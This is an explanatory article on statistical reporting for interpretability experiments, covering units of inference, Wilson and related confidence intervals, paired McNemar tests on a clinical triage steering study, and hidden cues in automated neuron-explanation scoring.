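# Statistical reporting for interpretability experiments: small samples, clustered positions, selected settings and many tests

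## What interpretability experiments count and what an interval says

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by examining the numbers inside it. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can record activations, change them or remove them, and see what happens to the output. Most of these experiments produce a count, such as a classifier getting 150 of 200 cases right or an intervention repairing 19 of 79 mistakes.

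Statistical reporting means stating how much that count would change if somebody ran the experiment again, and what would qualify as a rerun. Interpretability researchers have often skipped this. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) note that papers on circuits, the small sub-networks that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, seldom give any estimate of uncertainty. Some papers from autumn 2026 do better.

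### The experiments

Most of the examples can come from one medical study, which tried most of the standard tools on a single problem. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 short descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a hazard. The open model Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards and missed 79. The researchers wanted to know whether they could use the model's internals to recover the missed hazards.

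A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on recorded activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. In the triage study, the probes scored a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time. The activations carried information about the hazard even where the model's written answer missed it.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it generates text. Each run fixes a layer, a direction and a strength (*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, 2026). At the highest strength Basu and colleagues tried, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed without steering, but missed 4 of the 65 it had caught.

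*Activation patching* replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another, and *ablation* removes it altogether. Take the sentence "After Ann and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to". A researcher can swap in one component's activation from a version with different names and measure how much less strongly the model now favours "Ann". The difference between the patched run and the clean run is that component's effect for that sentence. (Labels are loose here. What the triage study calls activation patching moved activations along a computed direction at a chosen strength, which is closer to steering.)

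A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a limited number of entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept. Basu and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features and picked the 20 most associated with hazards. Holding these at the levels typical of hazards the model had caught recovered 0 of the 79.

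### From rows to a percentage

An invented experiment is easier to take apart than a real one. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry information about the truth of a statement. She writes 20 prompts with one statement each, ten true and ten false. She has already trained a probe on other data, and she applies it at ten token positions in every prompt. Her results file has 200 rows, which look like this:

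| Prompt | Token position | Statement | Probe output | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | true | true | 1 |
| 1 | 13 | true | true | 1 |
| 1 | 14 | true | true | 1 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 21 | false | true | 0 |

Each row is a *trial*, one scored run of the experiment, which here is one reading at one position. The last column adds up to 150, and 150 divided by 200 is 75%, the figure that goes into the abstract.

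The percentage doesn't show how the correct answers were distributed across prompts. Suppose the probe was right at all ten positions in 10 prompts, at seven positions in 5 prompts, and at three positions in the other 5, for a total of 100 + 35 + 15 = 150. If the probe was right at position 12 of a prompt, it is more likely to have been right at position 13 too, because both activations come from the same statement and the model computed the later one partly from the earlier text. So the 200 rows hold less information than 200 rows from 200 different prompts would.

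This is why an analysis needs a *unit of inference*, the thing it treats as independently sampled. In the probe experiment, the researcher wrote 20 prompts and measured positions within them, so the natural unit is the prompt.

Biologists have argued about the same problem for nearly a century. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, imagine a scientist who thinks male mice have heavier brains than female mice. She could get ten numbers by weighing one male and one female brain five times each, or by weighing five brains of each sex once. Only the second design can test the idea, because the first has just one animal of each sex, however many times she weighs each brain. They suggest asking separately which entity the conclusion is about, which entity the experimenter assigned to a condition, and which entity she measured.

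*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) covers experiments that inject a concept into a model's activations at various positions. The comparison run has no injection, so only the test prompts can affect its results, whatever the concept or injection position. The study therefore computes the intervals for that run from 30 cases per setting.

### Standard error, interval, coverage and p-value

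The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples. It is roughly the typical distance between the reported percentage and the true one. For a proportion p from n independent trials, the usual formula is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for tests of language models with right-or-wrong questions. For 150 successes in 200 trials, it gives √(0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

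A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 69% to 81%. It is unreliable when there are few trials or the rate is close to 0 or 100%, and an alternative such as the Wilson interval works better in those cases.

The "95%" describes the method. If the researcher repeated her experiment many times with fresh samples and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate, provided that every assumption behind the formula held. The share that actually contains it is the method's *coverage*. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) insist in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a single interval, such as her range from 69% to 81%, either contains the true rate or does not. They also calculate that, even in ideal conditions, the estimate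 from a second identical study lands inside the first study's 95% interval only 83% of the time, not 95%.

Trained people also misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals read statistical results. In one of those studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers were shown six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, so the 2% may understate people's understanding, but the review found the same kinds of mistake across many groups and countries.

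A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from a hypothesis's prediction as the observed one, if the hypothesis and every other assumption were correct. The hypothesis might be that the probe's true rate is 50%, the same as a coin flip. The p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. The interval contains all the true rates that a test would not reject at the 5% level, exactly if the test and the interval use the same formula and approximately otherwise.

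The other assumptions behind a p-value can change it greatly. Treating the 200 trials as independent gives a p-value of roughly one in a trillion for the probe. Averaging within each prompt first and testing the 20 averages gives about one in a thousand. The probe beats chance either way, but the first p-value is nine orders of magnitude smaller because it assumes that positions within a prompt are independent, which the data plainly contradict.

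### New samples of what?

All of these definitions rely on repeated samples, so somebody has to decide what the samples are samples of. Miller imagines that the questions in a test came from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* describes its intervals as estimates of how much a result would change with other data "of the same kind". In an interpretability experiment there are several kinds to choose from, and each one gives a different interval for the same 150 of 200:

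| What would be new next time | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, within the same 20 prompts | 2.4 points | 70% to 80% |
| All 200 cases, each from its own prompt | 3.1 points | 69% to 81% |
| Prompts, with ten positions in each | 6.6 points | 62% to 88% |
| Concepts other than truth | no data | none |
| Training runs of the model | no data | none |

The top row uses only the variation inside each prompt, treating the ten positions as a random draw. Ten of the prompts have perfect scores and contribute no variation at all, so the interval is narrow. The second row is the textbook formula, and it describes an experiment that the researcher did not run. The third row comes from the spread of the 20 prompt averages. (Having only 20 of them would justify a slightly wider interval still.)

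Suppose a paper reports the second row's interval as a 95% interval for new prompts. If the 6.6 points in the third row are right, intervals as wide as the second row's would contain the true rate only about 64% of the time.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the same distinction for AI tests in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* introduces a publication that separates *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider set of questions like them. On a test of difficult science questions, the simple formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, which needs wider intervals to account for the choice of questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

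No formula can fill in the last two rows of the table, because the researcher tested only one concept in one trained model. She is in the same position as the scientist with one male and one female mouse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which compares separately trained versions of a model, states this limit explicitly. Resampling the prompts doesn't change the trained models, so the resulting interval describes how the number would vary with another set of prompts, not with another training run. For results that subtract one trained model from another, the study adds a separate term for the variation between training runs, which it estimates from the cases with more than one run.

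Whether a probe works on these 20 prompts can be a good question, and the top row of the table is then the right one to use. The problem is when the abstract describes a different population from the interval. For example, "the model represents truth" sounds like a claim about new prompts, and probably about new kinds of statement too.

A fair objection to the third row is that the researcher wrote the 20 prompts instead of sampling them at random. Greenland and colleagues point out that the assumption of random sampling is easy to state but hard to satisfy. "New prompts" should probably be read as something like "other prompts that this researcher would have written by the same procedure", and a colleague's prompts could give results well outside the interval. The interval still seems far more useful than one with no stated population, because a reader can at least see what the procedure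 was.

A paper can state the population in a sentence or two. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) states that its intervals reflect variation across groups of vocabulary, with the model and the chosen components held fixed. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) names a matched pair of inputs as its sampling unit and states that its intervals are conditional on the selected components. Conferences have also started to ask for this information. The checklist printed with *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) requires authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture.

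### Four ways an honest count can mislead

Nobody has to cheat, or even miscount, for a figure like 75% to mislead.

There may be too few cases. Three out of four is also 75%, and one different answer would have made it 50% or 100%.

The cases may be related, like the ten positions in each prompt. Treating related cases as independent is a common mistake, even in fields with much longer statistical traditions. Lazic and colleagues checked 200 animal studies that treated the parents and measured the offspring. Only 22% clearly used the right sample size, and 46% counted related animals as independent. The effect can be large in AI research too. When Miller accounted for the many questions in a reading test that shared a passage, the standard error tripled.

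The reported setting may have been selected by a search. Basu and colleagues fitted probes at all 28 layers of Qwen, chose the best layer for steering, and tried five strengths there. Such searches are normal and often sensible, but the best of several noisy scores is usually best partly by luck, and an interval computed for the selected setting alone doesn't account for the search.

Finally, a project may run many tests. If it tests 20 effects and none are real, we should expect about one p-value below 0.05. The definition of a p-value assumes that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small, and a reader who sees only that result cannot check whether this is true.

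## A clinical triage study: intervals for small numbers of cases

The triage study by Basu and colleagues had 400 cases, but its main results rest on much smaller groups, such as the 79 hazards that Qwen missed and the 12 hazards from real patients. Interpretability experiments often produce groups this small, and the textbook interval is inaccurate for many of them.

### What the study found

A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard such as an overdose, a dangerous drug combination or a risk of suicide. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard. The models answered in free text, and a program counted an answer as flagging a hazard if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "urgent care".

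Besides Qwen, the researchers tested Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a *concept bottleneck* model whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 medical concepts. A user can set the level of any concept by hand. The first table gives the results without intervention. *Sensitivity* is the share of hazards that a model flagged, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it did not flag.

| Model | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Specificity | 95% interval |
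|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51 of 144 (35.4%) | 28.1% to 43.5% | 178 of 256 (69.5%) | 63.6% to 74.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 of 144 (45.1%) | 37.2% to 53.3% | 216 of 256 (84.4%) | 79.4% to 88.3% |

The researchers then tried to fix the misses and counted how many correct detections each intervention turned into misses. The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | 95% interval | Detections lost | 95% interval |
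|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 12.9% to 29.7% | 25 of 47 (53.2%) | 39.2% to 66.7% |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (30.6%) | 21.8% to 41.0% | 29 of 47 (61.7%) | 47.4% to 74.2% |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0% to 4.6% | 0 of 65 | 0% to 5.6% |
| Qwen, "activation patching" at layer 22 | 16 of 79 (20.3%) | 12.9% to 30.4% | 5 of 65 (7.7%) | 3.3% to 16.8% |
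| Qwen, steering at layer 23 | 19 of 79 (24.1%) | 16.0% to 34.5% | 4 of 65 (6.2%) | 2.4% to 14.8% |

All these intervals were calculated from the counts with Wilson's formula, and they match the published ones to within about half a percentage point. The paper's breakdown by source is an exception. Qwen caught 3 of the 12 real-world hazards. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 8.9% to 53.2% for that count, but the paper reports 7.0% to 59.1%.

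Basu and colleagues conclude that a model can hold nearly perfect information about hazards while current tools still fix only a minority of its mistakes. For these two models, the claim about the tools seems well supported. The size of the gap between information and behaviour is less certain. They put it at 53 percentage points by subtracting Qwen's 45% sensitivity from the probe's 98%. But the 98% measures how well the probe ranks cases, while sensitivity is the share of hazards detected. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and Qwen 70%, a gap of 26 points. Part of the probe's success might also come from recognising the source of a text. Most of the hazards were physician-written and most of the harmless cases were real messages, so a classifier that detected only the source would be right 80% of the time.

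The keyword list matters even more. The models often wrote phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the list didn't include. When the researchers refined the list, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, well outside the original interval of 37% to 53%. A confidence interval accounts for sampling variation but not for scoring errors, and correcting those errors moved the estimate by 28 percentage points, more than three times the interval's 8-point margin.

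The keyword problem may bias the estimated effect of steering, although the paper argues that it doesn't because it affects steered and unsteered answers equally. The refined list cut Qwen's misses from 79 to 39, so about half of the original misses were apparently warnings that used other words. Steering could have "corrected" some of those just by changing the phrasing.

### Deriving the Wilson interval

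The 19 corrections out of 79 give an observed rate p̂ of 24.1%. The textbook interval, also called the *Wald interval*, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The margin here is 9.4 points, so the interval runs from 14.6% to 33.5%.

The weakness of the Wald formula is its standard error, which depends on the unknown true rate but is calculated from the observed rate. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson avoided this substitution by testing each candidate value θ for the true rate. If θ were correct, the standard error would be √(θ(1 − θ)/n), which requires no estimate. The *score test* checks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of θ, and the Wilson interval contains every θ that passes.

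To find them all at once, write z for 1.96. A candidate passes if

|p̂ − θ| ≤ z √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Squaring both sides and multiplying by n gives

n(p̂ − θ)² ≤ z²θ(1 − θ).

Now multiply out and collect the powers of θ:

(n + z²)θ² − (2np̂ + z²)θ + np̂² ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is a parabola that opens upwards, so it is zero or negative only between its two roots. Those roots are the ends of the interval, and the school formula for quadratics finds them. Under the square root the terms 4n²p̂² cancel, which leaves z²(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²). With k successes in n trials, so that p̂ = k/n, the result is

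**(k + z²/2 ± z √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).**

With z = 1.96, z² is 3.84. For 19 of 79, the centre of the interval is (19 + 1.92)/(79 + 3.84) = 25.25%. The margin is √(19 × 60/79 + 0.96) = 3.92 multiplied by 1.96/82.84, which gives 9.28 points, so the interval is 16.0% to 34.5%. For the 4 lost detections out of 65, the centre is 5.92/68.84 = 8.60% and the margin is 6.18 points, so the interval is 2.4% to 14.8%. Both intervals match the published ones.

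The centre of the interval is the rate the researchers would have seen with about two extra successes and two extra failures, so it lies a little closer to 50% than the observed rate does. This hardly matters with hundreds of trials, but with 12 trials, an observed rate of 25% gives a centre of 31%.

A researcher can also calculate limits on the Wilson interval's width in advance. O'Neill (2021), in *Mathematical Properties and Finite-Population Correction for the Wilson Score Interval*, proves that the width always lies between z²/(n + z²) and z/√(n + z²). With 79 cases, that is between 4.6 and 21.5 points, whatever the observed rate. If a project needs to estimate a rate to within five points either way, and the rate could be anywhere near 50%, 79 cases are too few.

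### Zero out of twenty

Suppose a researcher steers a model on 20 prompts and never gets the behaviour she wants. In the Wald formula p̂ is 0, so p̂(1 − p̂) and the standard error are also 0. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, as if 20 failures proved that steering never works. The interval also has zero width at 20 successes out of 20, because 1 − p̂ is 0.

The interval collapses because its formula treats the observed rate as the true rate. If the true rate were 0%, results wouldn't vary, but a true rate of 5% would also produce no successes in 20 trials about 36% of the time.

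The score test computes a standard error from each candidate rate θ, and the interval includes the rates that are within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. At θ = 16% the standard error is √(0.16 × 0.84/20) = 8.2 points, so the observed 0% is 1.95 standard errors away and 16% is inside the interval. At 17% the distance is 2.02 standard errors, so 17% is outside. With k = 0 the full formula gives a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/23.84 = 16.1%. With 20 successes out of 20, the lower limit is n/(n + z²) = 20/23.84 = 83.9% and the upper limit is 100%, so a perfect score on 20 prompts is compatible with a method that fails about one time in six.

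O'Neill compares these limits with the "rule of three", by which an event that never happened in n trials probably has a rate below 3/n. The rule gives limits of 15% for 20 trials and 3.8% for 79, slightly below Wilson's 16.1% and 4.6%.

The sparse autoencoder intervention in the triage study had zero successes. The interval of 0% to 4.6% rules out a correction rate of 10%, but only for the intervention that actually ran. Basu and colleagues found no corrections or lost detections at either strength, and none when they edited random features instead. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. A coding error that kept the edits from reaching the model would also produce these zeros, and it seems worth ruling out first because random edits in other parts of the study changed many answers.

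### Other intervals

Several other intervals also avoid the collapse. The *Agresti–Coull* interval adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. The *Clopper–Pearson* interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a result this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the true rate at which a result this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. A *Bayesian* interval starts from an assumption about which true rates are plausible, usually that all are equally likely, and updates it with the data. Under that usual assumption, k successes in n trials give a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval is its middle 95%.

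The last column of this table gives each method's coverage for 20 trials when the true rate is 5%. Coverage is the sum of the exact probabilities of the outcomes whose intervals contain 5%.

| Method | 0 of 20 | 3 of 12 | 19 of 79 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.5% to 49.5% | 14.6% to 33.5% | 64% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 8.9% to 53.2% | 16.0% to 34.5% | 92% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0% to 19.4% | 8.5% to 54.0% | 15.9% to 34.7% | 98% |
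| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 5.5% to 57.2% | 15.1% to 35.0% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 9.1% to 53.8% | 16.0% to 34.6% | 92% |

(For 0 of 20, the Agresti–Coull formula gives a lower limit of −2.7%, which the table cuts off at zero.)

The Wald interval's coverage is only 64% almost entirely because it collapses, and so misses the true rate, in the 36% of experiments that produce no successes. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated the opposite case, a true rate of 95%, and found that Wald intervals contained it 66% of the time with 20 trials and only 40% with 10. Such high rates are realistic in AI research, where many classifiers now score above 90%.

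Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage by using wider intervals. For 3 of 12, its interval is about a sixth wider than Wilson's, which has no such guarantee. Over sample sizes from 10 to 250 and true rates from 50% to 95%, the lowest coverage Anglin found was 89% for Wilson and 92.5% for Agresti–Coull. Anglin prefers Agresti–Coull because it is simple and conservative. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for samples of 15 to 100 and recommends Wilson for a single proportion. The choice between Wilson and Agresti–Coull hardly matters, as the 19 of 79 column shows.

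No formula can do much with three trials, but some advocates of the Wilson interval overstate its coverage. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for tests of AI agents and describes its coverage as close to the target even with three trials and success rates near 0 or 1. If the true rate is 95%, a single failure in three trials is enough to bring the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval down to 94%, below the true rate. The interval therefore covers the true rate only when all three trials succeed, which happens 86% of the time.

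### How many cases are enough?

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results has a roughly normal distribution. The 1.96 comes from that normal distribution. Miller's first recommendation for tests of language models is to compute standard errors using this theorem. He considers it applicable whenever there are "a large number of questions". He doesn't specify how many, and one of his illustrations uses a coding test with 164 questions.

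Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT) for small tests. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total. Then they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

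Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller datasets did worse. *Bootstrap* intervals, which are based on the spread of results across many resamples of the data, also fell short. If all 20 observed results are failures, every resample is all failures too, so the interval has zero width. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their targets. Bowyer and colleagues call the shortfall "a fairly catastrophic failure". This seems too strong for 100 questions, where 7.5% of intervals miss the true rate instead of 5%, but fair for 10.

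Their design favours the Bayesian interval because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees that its average coverage is right. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide for small samples, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of intervals based on the central limit theorem.

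Bowyer and colleagues accept using the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Miller suggests that new tests include at least 1,000 questions to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. The two papers conflict only on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, such as Miller's 164-question example.

How much the conflict matters there depends on the score. If a model gets 137 of 164 questions right, the Wald interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference unlikely to change any decision. If the model gets 163 right, the Wald interval is 98.2% to an impossible 100.6%, while the Wilson interval is 96.6% to 99.9%. So the total number of trials is a poor guide by itself to whether the normal approximation will work. The smaller of the two counts, successes or failures, is probably a better guide.

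Bowyer and colleagues make a practical argument that doesn't depend on any sample-size threshold. It is hard to know in advance whether a sample is large enough for the central limit theorem, and the alternatives take one or two lines of code and do no worse on large samples. This argument seems right, and it is stronger for interpretability than for benchmarks. Groups of 79, 65, 47 and 12 are all well inside the disputed range. These simple intervals all assume independent trials, so they can't be used unmodified on ten token positions from one prompt.

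### Two methods on the same cases

With steering at layer 23, Qwen caught 19 hazards it had previously missed and missed 4 it had previously caught, so the total caught rose from 65 to 80 out of 144. The Wilson intervals overlap, at 37.2% to 53.3% without steering and 47.4% to 63.4% with it, and treating the two results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.08. A reader might conclude from either analysis that steering made no clear difference.

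But both conditions were tested on the same 144 cases. For 121 of them, steering did not change whether the model was right, so they don't show whether it helps or harms. The other 23 are *discordant*: the model got them right under one condition and wrong under the other. If steering had no tendency either way, each discordant case would be as likely to improve as to get worse, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then be. If b and c are the two discordant counts, the exact two-sided p-value, as *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) defines it, is twice the probability of min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses, capped at 1. For the observed split of 19 to 4, this is 0.003.

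An older approximation compares (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) with a chi-square distribution. Basu and colleagues used it, as did *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). It gives nearly the same answer here.

A p-value doesn't show the size of the effect, so the comparison also needs an interval for the difference. The *Bonett–Price* interval adds one case to each discordant count and two to the total. With b̃ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and c̃ = (c + 1)/(n + 2), it is

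b̃ − c̃ ± z √((b̃ + c̃ − (b̃ − c̃)²)/(n + 2)).

With b = 19, c = 4 and n = 144, the gain in sensitivity is 10.4 percentage points (interval 3.8 to 16.8).

This still favors steering, because the researchers computed the steering direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and 10.0 was the best of five strengths. The counts also cover only hazards. A direction that made the model tell everybody to call a doctor would correct all 79 misses and lose no detections, so the effect on the 256 harmless cases matters just as much.

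Why does comparing the two separate intervals fail? Even for independent samples it is too strict. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.77 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level, because independent errors partly cancel. Pairing removes a further source of noise. Some cases are hard under both conditions, and that shared difficulty drops out of the difference. In an example from Miller, two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller gives the saving as a third, but his own inputs make it a half.)

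In Steerling, setting the hazard concepts to zero corrected 17 of 85 misses, and setting random concepts to zero corrected 26. The paper doesn't say how many cases were corrected by both. The p-value of a paired test depends on that overlap, although the percentages and their separate intervals don't. If all 17 were among the 26, the discordant split is 9 to 0 and the p-value is 0.004, which would mean that random concepts did significantly better. If there was no overlap, the split is 26 to 17 and the p-value is 0.22.

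The paper's p-value of 0.84 for hazard against random concepts can't come from the hazard cases in the table. After the interventions, Steerling flagged 39 of the 132 physician-written hazards in one condition and 44 in the other, and no possible overlap between those groups gives a p-value above about 0.66. Perhaps the test included the harmless cases too. For the weakest reported comparison between steering and a random direction in Qwen, 5 corrections against 7, the researchers considered every possible overlap and found that p was at least 0.48. Reporting the discordant counts would have settled both questions.

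With few discordant cases, even a paired test has little power. *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026) put 120 questions to a model with and without a structured memory of the patient. The model got 108 right without the memory and 112 with it. Only six answers were discordant, so the split must have been 5 to 1, and the exact p-value is 0.22. With six discordant cases, all six have to go the same way to reach significance at the 5% level, and five cases are too few to reach it at all. The paper warns about this low power but reports the interval for the difference as "not estimated". The Bonett–Price formula gives −1.2 to +7.8 percentage points. This interval is more useful than the p-value because it shows that the memory could plausibly add nothing or nearly eight points.

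The exact test is also a little cautious. Arawjo recommends a *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.125 for the memory experiment. He recommends the Bonett–Price method for the interval. In his simulations, it had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose, and no bootstrap interval for paired yes-or-no data reached its target coverage even with 100 cases. His software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

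*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) already reports paired results this way, with exact McNemar tests and an interval for each paired difference, on sets of about 20 items. It also reports reruns of some models with nothing changed. On one set, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of 18 items, although its total scores were similar, at 9 of 18 in the first run and 8 of 18 in the second.

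Seven verdicts changed without any intervention, so a correction rate can include changes that the intervention did not cause. If researchers rerun only the cases that a model missed, any changed verdict counts as a correction. In the triage study, steering Qwen at a lower strength corrected 5 misses and lost 5 detections, and a random direction corrected 7 and lost 7. Reruns with no real effect would give roughly this pattern. McNemar's test allows for such noise because it also counts changes for the worse, provided that the two runs differ only in the intervention. Here the researchers may also have changed how Qwen chose tokens, sampling with some randomness at baseline but taking the most likely token at each step under steering.

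## Scoring neuron explanations: how to report agreement

The triage study used a list of phrases as its scorer. Interpretability researchers increasingly use a language model instead, because one sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check each explanation by hand. They often justify this choice by reporting how often the model agrees with a person or another model.

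### Scores for 400 neurons

A *neuron* is a single entry in the list of activations that a layer computes. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of what activates neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. To score an explanation, they gave it to a *simulator* (also GPT-4) along with some text, and the simulator predicted the neuron's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

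Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked whether a scorer could do well on such tests without using the explanation. He sampled 400 of the neurons, reused GPT-4's explanations, and scored them with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev rated how well each token fitted the explanation, using a ten-level scale.

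| Method | Uses the explanation? | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | yes | 0.197 |
| GPT-4's simulator | yes | 0.160 |
| Jev, shuffled explanations | a wrong one | 0.017 |
| First five passages high, the rest low | no | 0.227 |
| True average activation of each passage | no | 0.288 |

After a pilot with 40 neurons, Chen fixed the main comparison and the wording of its possible outcomes. Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons, which met the preregistered criterion for "significantly higher". But the lead depends on the measure. When Chen compared only the rank order of the activations, GPT-4 was slightly ahead (0.083 against 0.074, p = 0.051).

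The last two rows of the table matter more than who won. OpenAI's test set for each neuron mixes the passages that activate it most with random passages, and the data file lists the top five first. A rule that predicts high activation throughout those five, and none elsewhere, beats GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 never saw the order of the file, so it couldn't have used this rule. But the result shows that a scorer can get a higher average score than GPT-4 just by telling the most active passages from the rest, with no idea which tokens matter. (The last row is a ceiling for that strategy, since it uses the true activations.)

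### Cues in the test items

Chen found stronger cues on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of sparse autoencoder features and their scores. One of its tests, called *fuzzing*, marks some tokens in a snippet and asks a language model whether they fit the explanation. The feature is active in positive items and inactive in negative ones. The software that builds the items marks an average of 3.6 tokens in the negatives and 1.9 in the positives.

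So a rule can count the marks and ignore everything else. Chen compared it with the stored language-model scorers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on positives and accuracy on negatives. Over 500 features, the rule reached 0.969 and the language models 0.838. The rule had an advantage, because Chen supplied the number of marks the negatives carry. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, a version without that information reached 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models.

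Snippet length and position revealed more about the activations. Neuronpedia cuts 17-token snippets around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token 91% of the time. Predicting activation only on that token gives a correlation of 0.73.

One way to check whether a cue that could raise a score has done so is the *shuffled-explanation control*, which gives the scorer an explanation of something else and keeps the items the same. Any part of the score that comes from the items alone would remain. On the 400 neurons, Jev's score fell from 0.197 to 0.017. On new text that Chen cut at random positions to remove the position cue, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. This seems like good evidence that Jev uses the explanations, but a reader still can't tell whether a stored score of 0.84 is impressive without knowing that counting marks gets 0.97.

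### "Not shown"

Researchers mostly use these scores to choose between explanations or to rank features, so the cues could matter in practice if they change those choices. Chen preregistered a test of this with one scorer, Jev, on two sets of items, the stored snippets and the new text. For 49 features, Neuronpedia held 105 explanations by different models. Jev scored all of them on both sets and gave the same explanation the highest score each time for 36 of the 49 features.

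Chen decided in advance that the cues would count as changing the choice if the two sets disagreed on at least 25% of features and also disagreed significantly more than two halves of the same set. The sets disagreed on 13 of 49 features (27%), which meets the first condition. But random halves of the same set disagreed 25% of the time for one set and 31% for the other, and a half of one set disagreed with a half of the other 29% of the time. The measured disagreement is therefore about what noise alone would produce. Chen recorded the outcome as "not shown" and added that ten windows of text per feature were too few to settle the matter, so the result is not evidence that the cues are harmless.

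A separate preregistered test of whether the cues reorder the features themselves also ended in "not shown". Chen then planted a cue to check whether the test could detect harm, and it reported harm in 0 of 200 simulated datasets. The planted cue had raised scores but barely changed the ranking, so there was little harm to detect. It is still unknown how large a reordering would have to be for the test to detect it.

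### Raw agreement and chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases on which two sets of verdicts match. It is an ordinary proportion, so the Wilson interval from the triage study applies if the cases are independent. For 36 matches in 49 cases, the interval runs from 60% to 84%.

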